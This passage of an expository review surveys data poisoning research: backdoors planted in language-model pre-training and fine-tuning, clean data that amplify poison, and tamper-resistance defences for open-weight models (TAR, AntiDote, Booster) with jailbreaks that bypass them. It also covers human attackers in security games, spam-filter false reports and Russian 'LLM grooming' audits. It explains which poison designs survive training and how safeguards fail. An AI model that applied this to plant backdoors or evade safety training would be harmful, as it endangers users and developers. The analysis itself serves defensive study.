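These results show that the percentage of poisoned data can be a misleading measure of how hard an attacker's task is, but not that 250 documents would be enough to plant any behaviour in any model. Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that developers apply before release. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued pre-training on clean text.

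In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that later training on clean data did not remove a backdoor planted during pre-training, and that larger models were more vulnerable. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train them as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1% of the pre-training tokens poisoned and a trigger that occurs in ordinary requests, the agents ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest.

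These attacks used far more than 250 documents, however. When Hu and colleagues used another, rarer trigger and reduced the poison for the largest model to 2,500 documents, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The rate was 20% in a comparable run with 0.1% poison. They trained only one model at each of the lower poison levels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the amount of poison clearly mattered.

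How the attacker wrote the documents also made a large difference. With the ordinary trigger, two designs that used the same amount of poison succeeded 3% and 93% of the time on the largest model. Hu and colleagues found the better design by thinking about what later training would leave intact, without computing a gradient. An attacker can therefore usefully anticipate the learner without solving a bilevel problem.

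In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make models mention a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever they performed one kind of task. Across 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 39% of the time on average. For 11 of the models, the best of 16 versions of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Mentioning the chosen item five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate, but model size had no consistent effect.

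Researchers disagree about the effect of model size partly because they measure different things. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity changes during training, so a comparison between sizes may depend on when training stops.

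### When clean data strengthen the poison

In the simple calculation above, clean data have no effect. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a backdoor failed without clean data and worked with them. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. The copy never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

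Next, they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. The new copy responded in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training did not explain the change. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German responses was at most 4%, so more poisoned data could not replace the clean data.

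Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share of poisoned data. German answers were most frequent, at 59%, when 30% of the data was poisoned, and never appeared when all or none of it was. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training on it separately would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so the learner can attribute the German to either. Let $u$ be the part it attributes to the task and $v$ the part it attributes to the trigger. If the clean examples, $n_c$ in number, involve exactly the same task, the learner minimises

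$$n_p (u + v - 1)^2 + n_c u^2 + a u^2 + c v^2.$$

The last two terms are regularisation. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task is a much larger feature of the prompt than a single name. Without clean data, the learner therefore attributes the German mostly to the task, and it does not answer in German in an ordinary conversation, where there is no list to continue. Clean examples show the same task without the German, so the learner has to attribute it to the name. The solution is

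$$v = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)}.$$

When $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $v$ is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples. It stays at 0.03 with 100,000 poisoned examples, but adding 100,000 clean examples to the original 5,000 poisoned ones raises it to 0.76. Clarke and colleagues chose these values of $a$ and $c$ for illustration, so the close match with the experiment does not test the model.

A fixed-model calculation would also miss the effect of clean examples in this regression. At the original model, $u$ and $v$ are both zero, and so is the gradient of every clean example, because the model already answers those correctly. Gradient matching at that point would therefore assign the clean examples no influence. They change the outcome only by changing the curvature of the loss, which implicit differentiation accounts for through the Hessian. An attacker who can choose which clean data to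 add, or a defender who scores training examples one at a time, could therefore make mistakes by ignoring how the rest of training responds.

The effect also appeared in two tests that did not involve hidden signals in lists of numbers. In a small image classifier, 500 digits marked with a white patch and wrongly labelled as 7 made the model read 10% of other patched digits as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits of the same kinds, without the patch, raised this to 61%, while adding 9,000 digits of other kinds instead lowered it to 6%. In the other test, the poisoned examples showed a model exploiting flaws in how its work was graded, under a prompt that encouraged this. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers under that prompt from 7% to 16%, although every version was trained for the same number of steps.

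The amount of poison still matters. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. When the poison became so rare that most training steps contained none, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the backdoor without clean data when trained on 50,000 poisoned lists, which the regression does not explain. The German backdoor disappeared in Gemma when Clarke and colleagues replaced their optimiser with plain gradient descent on small batches. They tested fine-tuning on two small language models, mostly with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Nobody knows yet whether clean data can also strengthen poison during pre-training.

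### Training against a simulated attacker

When a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, the attacker does the training. A few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer moves first by releasing the weights, so she can try to choose weights that make this fine-tuning fail.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed an early method of this kind, called TAR. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned $\theta$, the developer solves

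$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_1 \, \mathbb{E}_A \big[ L_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_2 \, L_{\text{useful}}(\theta).$$

The developer's loss has two terms. The first is low if the model remains safe after attacks drawn from a training set of attackers, and the second is low if the released model is still useful. In each round, the developer simulates several fine-tuning attacks, measures the safety loss at the end of each, and adjusts the original weights.

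Computing the exact gradient would require unrolling every simulated attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed change added to the weights, so that a small shift in the released weights shifts the attacked weights by the same amount. This approximation can be far off. In the earlier unrolling example, each training step kept 80% of any change in the starting point, so only 33% remained after five steps, whereas TAR would assume 100%. After enough steps the starting point would not matter, and no choice of released weights could stop the attacker. Neural networks have many possible end points, so their starting weights may matter for longer, but tamper resistance still depends on the attacker's budget. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will not spend a large fraction of the pre-training compute.

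The developer's choice of objective also matters. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's training loss, but the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. For the task of withholding dangerous knowledge, making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible worked better, and eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout its training. They tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of them unlike those used in training, and reported that it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

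Later in 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues) examined whether such resistance lasts. TAR also did much worse in later comparisons, including those in *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026). *AntiDote* objects that simulating fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and that TAR's approximate gradients may underestimate the attacker.

AntiDote replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network that acts as the attacker. This network receives the language model's internal activations on a harmful prompt and produces a LoRA change to the language model's weights, intended to make it prefer a harmful answer to a safe one. In alternating steps, the attacking network learns to produce more damaging changes while the language model is frozen, and the language model learns to prefer the safe answer with those changes applied.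 Because the attacker's change is now the output of a network, the developer can differentiate through it. In a separate step, the developer trains the model to remain useful without the harmful changes applied, so that the two goals interfere less.

Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on data that were 20% harmful and measured the percentage of unsafe answers. The table gives results for four of the models and the average over all ten. Booster, an earlier defence, uses a penalty based on the gradient of the harmful loss, without a learned attacker.

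| Model | No special defence | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.6B | 31.5 | 24.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 28.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Average of ten models | 38.6 | 29.0 | 9.6 | 7.4 |

AntiDote had the lowest rate on nine of the ten models, and its accuracy on ordinary tasks roughly matched or exceeded that of the other methods. But Booster achieved, on average, about 93% of AntiDote's reduction. Lu and colleagues similarly found that, in poisoning image classifiers, a single training step between the attacker's moves gave most of the benefit of modelling the learner. Booster did better than AntiDote when the attacker fine-tuned on school mathematics problems mixed with harmful data, with 6.5% unsafe answers compared with 8.8%.

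The fine-tuning in these tests differs from the attacks in AntiDote's training, where the attacking network produces its change in one go and never trains on a dataset. The defence therefore generalises to some extent. Sanyal and colleagues also tried 52 other attacks, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and direct changes to activations and weights. AntiDote kept the rate of unsafe answers low against most of them. Booster and TAR did slightly better against prompts that presented a harmful request as hypothetical or buried it among harmless instructions. Sanyal and colleagues think that the model's activations look normal on such prompts, so a defence trained to counter abnormal activations does not respond. The 52 attacks appear to have been a fixed list, but an attacker who knew about AntiDote could look for more attacks that keep activations looking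 normal.

Attackers may also skip fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues had explicitly left jailbreaks out of their threat model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied simple, well-known attacks that involved no fine-tuning to models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. Success rates on three sets of harmful requests rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The safeguards' designers assumed that an attacker would have to teach the model harmful behaviour, but pre-trained models already contain a good deal of harmful knowledge that an attacker only has to bring out.

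The learner in the wine example would have the same problem if she misjudged her rival's costs, but here the developer has misjudged the kind of attack and not just its strength. Training against more varied attackers may help, but the developer still has to think of them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the pre-training data. The developer then does not have to predict how an attacker would extract that material, although the attacker could still try to teach it to the model afterwards.

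## Human attackers and deployed systems

Most of the attackers described so far were algorithms that researchers wrote to exploit a learner. The results show how much an attacker could gain by anticipating learning, but give little idea of how many real attackers do so.

There are good reasons to assume that few human attackers anticipate a learning defender. Quantal response is simple, with only one parameter to estimate, and models descended from it have predicted people's choices fairly well. Deception also requires the attacker to give up something now for an uncertain gain later. In the two-target example, the deceiver would have needed more than 1,000 later attacks to recover what it gave up. A poacher who may be arrested next month, or whose rivals may reach the unguarded area first, has even less reason to mislead the rangers.

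### Games with human attackers

Researchers test behaviour models by asking people to play the attacker in a security game. In some early tests, a robust planning method called MATCH, which avoids modelling the attacker, beat quantal response even when there were plenty of data. In response, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) introduced SUQR, which weights coverage, reward and penalty separately and did better than MATCH in games with 547 people. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, SUQR models also significantly outperformed quantal response. But SUQR was originally meant for single-round games, and an attacker who plays only once gains nothing by misleading the defender.

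Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, ran a longer experiment in which the defender kept learning from the same people. Participants recruited online played poachers trying to snare a hippopotamus in a park of 25 cells, 9 of them guarded at any time. They could see the rewards and penalties, and a map showed the chance of meeting a ranger in each cell. In the first round the rangers played their maximin strategy. The researchers then fitted a model to the recorded choices, computed a new patrol from it, and invited the same people back, for five rounds in all. Each version of the experiment took a little over two weeks on average and began with 42 to 49 people, about 38 of whom played every round.

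SUQR ran into trouble immediately. Fitted to the first round, it gave coverage a positive weight, as if poachers were attracted to rangers, although people had in fact avoided the most heavily guarded cells. A defender who believed this model would choose a fixed patrol and leave some cells permanently unguarded. Kar and colleagues corrected the problem by replacing the coverage probability $p$ with a perceived probability,

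$$f(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}.$$

With $\delta = 2.2$ and $\gamma = 2.4$, values taken from an example, a 25% chance of meeting a ranger feels like 14% and a 75% chance feels like 97%. Including the distance to each cell and using animal density instead of reward roughly halved the error in predicting where people would attack, from 0.20 to 0.10 on one layout of animals and from 0.21 to 0.11 on another.

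Better predictions did not immediately produce better patrols. In round 2, the defender did significantly worse with every existing model than she would have by staying with maximin. On one layout, her average payoff was −5.26 with the corrected SUQR, compared with −0.18 for maximin. Kar and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the data. People had seen only one patrol in the first round, so the defender had to guess how they would respond to unfamiliar levels of coverage.

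Their own model, SHARP, avoided most of this loss, with a payoff of −0.10 in the same round. It accounts for the way people learn too. After a successful attack, people chose a similar target in the next round 75% of the time, compared with only 52% after a failure. SHARP therefore treats a type of target as more attractive after successful attacks on it and less attractive after failed ones. It makes only a small adjustment in early rounds, when the data are least informative. SHARP also did better in later games with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia.

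These participants were reacting to their own past results, which is different from planning to influence the defender's next model. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior*, which studies a game where attackers try to avoid decoy computers, the models that best matched human play also learned from experience. A good fit for such models does not rule out anticipation, but it means that less of the players' behavior needs to be explained by it.

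Participants in the poaching game had little reason to deceive the rangers. Kar and colleagues do not mention telling them that the rangers would learn from their choices, though an alert player might have guessed it from the changing maps. Anyone who finished all five rounds received $5 in fixed payments, and the average total was $7.60, so performance bonuses averaged about 50 cents a round. A deceiver would have given up part of that bonus to change about one fortieth of a round's data, and would have shared any benefit from a worse patrol with everyone else. Independent poachers in a real park face the same free-rider problem, but a large gang could keep more of the benefit.

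The defender's later results also suggest that the participants were not deceiving her effectively. On one layout, the corrected SUQR beat maximin in rounds 3, 4 and 5. An attacker who could fake any payoffs, as in Gan and colleagues' theorem, would have left her with no benefit from learning. The theorem does not apply directly, because the defender in this experiment knew the payoffs. A more direct test would check whether participants switched to better targets in the final round, as deceivers should when they no longer have a reason to mislead the defender. Kar and colleagues do not report such a test.

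### How many steps ahead people reason

Levels of reasoning can be measured with a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level 0 players pick at random, their average is 50. A level 1 player who expects this picks 33, and a level 2 player picks 22. A player who reasoned without limit and expected others to do the same would pick 0.

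Butler and colleagues cite the finding that most people reason at low levels. This finding would rule out long chains of deception and counter-deception, but not deception itself, because their deceiver is only at level 2. If levels follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, as in the earlier example, about 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 44% at level 2 or above.

That 44% does not estimate how many poachers deceive rangers. Players in a guessing game know the rules and what they can win. A deceptive poacher must first find out that the rangers fit a model to snares, then guess how they use it, and then wait weeks or months for a new patrol. Professional criminals might also reason further ahead than volunteers because they have more practice and more at stake. Kar and colleagues did not measure how many steps ahead their participants reasoned, so their experiment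 does not show which of these differences matters more.

### Patrol records from wildlife parks

The PAWS software was originally built on a version of SUQR that learns separate parameters for each recorded attack. In the poaching game, the corrected form of this model did worst in every round on both layouts where the researchers tested it. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* describes a later version of PAWS and reports field tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia that supported the software's predictions of poaching risk.

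Accurate predictions are weak evidence that nobody is manipulating the records, though they do show that the records help predict where snares will be. A poacher who sets decoy snares in the same places every month makes the model look accurate, because rangers search where it predicts snares and find the decoys. If he instead abandoned the decoys once the patrols had moved, as in the GAMBO simulations, the predictions would fail, but the failure would be noticeable only if he had set a large share of the snares.

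Failed predictions would not prove deception either. Poachers who avoid places where they have lost snares will move away from the patrols even if they never think about the model. Rangers also miss many snares. If poachers set ten snares in each of two areas, and rangers find 80% in the first and 20% in the second, the rangers will record eight snares in the first area and two in the second. The records would be the same if the poachers had set only eight and two and the rangers had found them all.

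Rangers could reduce the ambiguity by sending some patrols to randomly chosen areas, including areas the model predicts are safe. This would reveal snares that the usual patrols were missing, but not why they were there. The records do not link snares to individual poachers, so they cannot be used to identify a poacher who behaves strangely. Informants or interviews with arrested poachers might help identify one. The deceptive poacher remains hypothetical because neither the field tests nor the poaching game documents a real one.

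### False reports to a spam filter

Direct evidence shows that attackers try to influence spam filters that learn. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

The spammers probably made such reports to get Gmail to treat similar emails more leniently, since they had little other reason to make them. They may not have been targeting the classifier's training data in particular, because Gmail also tracked senders' reputations. Bursztein reports the attempts but gives no figures for how much they changed the filter or how much extra spam got through.

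The usual argument about the cost of deception is much weaker here, because a spammer loses no sales by filing a false report. The main cost is getting enough accounts, which criminals can buy on the black market.

The method was also much cruder than a bilevel attack. It resembled the label flipping that Lu and colleagues tested, which harmed logistic regression but barely affected neural networks. Gmail combined a large linear classifier with a deep network and other systems, so we cannot predict from those experiments how the false reports would have affected it.

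Bursztein recommends several defences that do not require a model of the spammer. The defender can limit how many training examples come from any one user. If 1,000 accounts each file 1,000 false reports, a limit of ten per account cuts the total from a million to 10,000. She can also run a newly trained filter alongside the old one and compare their decisions before relying on the new one, and refuse to release any filter that fails on a trusted collection of emails, similar to the trusted data that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used for re-tuning.

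*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, as an example of data poisoning because conversations with users rapidly changed how it behaved. Users did not need sophisticated planning, since they could see the results of their messages almost at once.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

In February 2024, a French government agency exposed a group of pro-Russian websites now usually called the Pravda network. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a new language model, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites mostly repeat material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether the sites have changed what chatbots tell people.

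The evidence of intent is suggestive but indirect. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). People now call this tactic "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, points to a January 2025 talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist, about using Russian narratives to influence AI. The talk shows that somebody close to Russian officials had the idea, but not that the network's operators were acting on it. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the threat, because it was launching a service to protect AI models from such campaigns.

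NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) presented the network as a deliberate and successful attack. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

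*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this interpretation. Its researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts, including five adapted from NewsGuard's report, and repeated each several times in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network, usually while casting doubt on what it said. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers attributed the results to data voids, topics on which little reliable information is available. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters.

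Their main test does not separate the two explanations as well as they suggest. They argue that successful grooming would lead chatbots to cite the network on many kinds of question. But poison also works best where nothing contradicts it. Extending the earlier backdoor calculation shows this. Suppose that $n_p$ articles make a false claim, $n_c$ articles contradict it, and regularisation has the weight of $c$ articles. The strength of the claim in the trained model is then

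$$v = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c + c}.$$

With $n_p = 100$ and $c = 10$, this is 0.91 if nobody has contradicted the claim and 0.10 if 900 articles have. Similarly, a chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented it. A propagandist can therefore exploit such a data void, as Lawfare points out, or create one by making up an event.

Later audits produced very different figures, partly because they covered different topics. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models to 6,000 questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on topics chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from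 a different Russian outlet, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims spread by the network | 33.5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Claims by the network, some very obscure | 5% |
| Demos | Claims by another Russian outlet | about 17% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives | under 10% |
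| Global Disinformation Index | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |

The audits also count repetition differently. The last row includes answers that attributed a claim to Russian sources or cast doubt on it. Only about 20% of Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's presented a contested claim as true. Greene and Shapiro found lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine than for questions based on propaganda. A user is therefore unlikely to meet these claims by chance, but the risk is greater for someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure rumour they have already heard.

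*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) reports results from the 2026 Latvian election that fit neither side's explanation well. The researchers collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants, which cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions. A coordinated campaign might be expected to raise the rate before the election, but it did not rise. But the hostile sources also appeared most often on well-documented topics, where there was no void to fill. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources in each language. They also found the answers generally factual, so a citation is not a good measure of whether a chatbot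 has adopted a false claim.

Another limitation of auditing finished chatbots is that a false answer may come from training data or from a web search made seconds earlier. Only the first case involves a learner in the sense used for poisoning. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false accusations about a US Senate candidate from a Russia-linked video in October 2026. The video had appeared less than two weeks before that piece was published, so search is a much more likely explanation than training. Its makers may also have been trying to influence voters directly, without thinking about chatbots.

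Blocking suspicious sites does not necessarily remove false claims from a model's answers. Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1, but 10 answers agreed with the false claim without the list and 13 did with it. The sample is too small to show a difference in either direction. The claims could have reached the model through other websites or through its training, and this test does not show which.

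Researchers could measure the effect of training by training two copies of a model, one with the network's articles and one without, and questioning both with web search turned off. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing the network's sites and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data without waiting for such a measurement. It also reports filtering Russian-language text by topic because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's.
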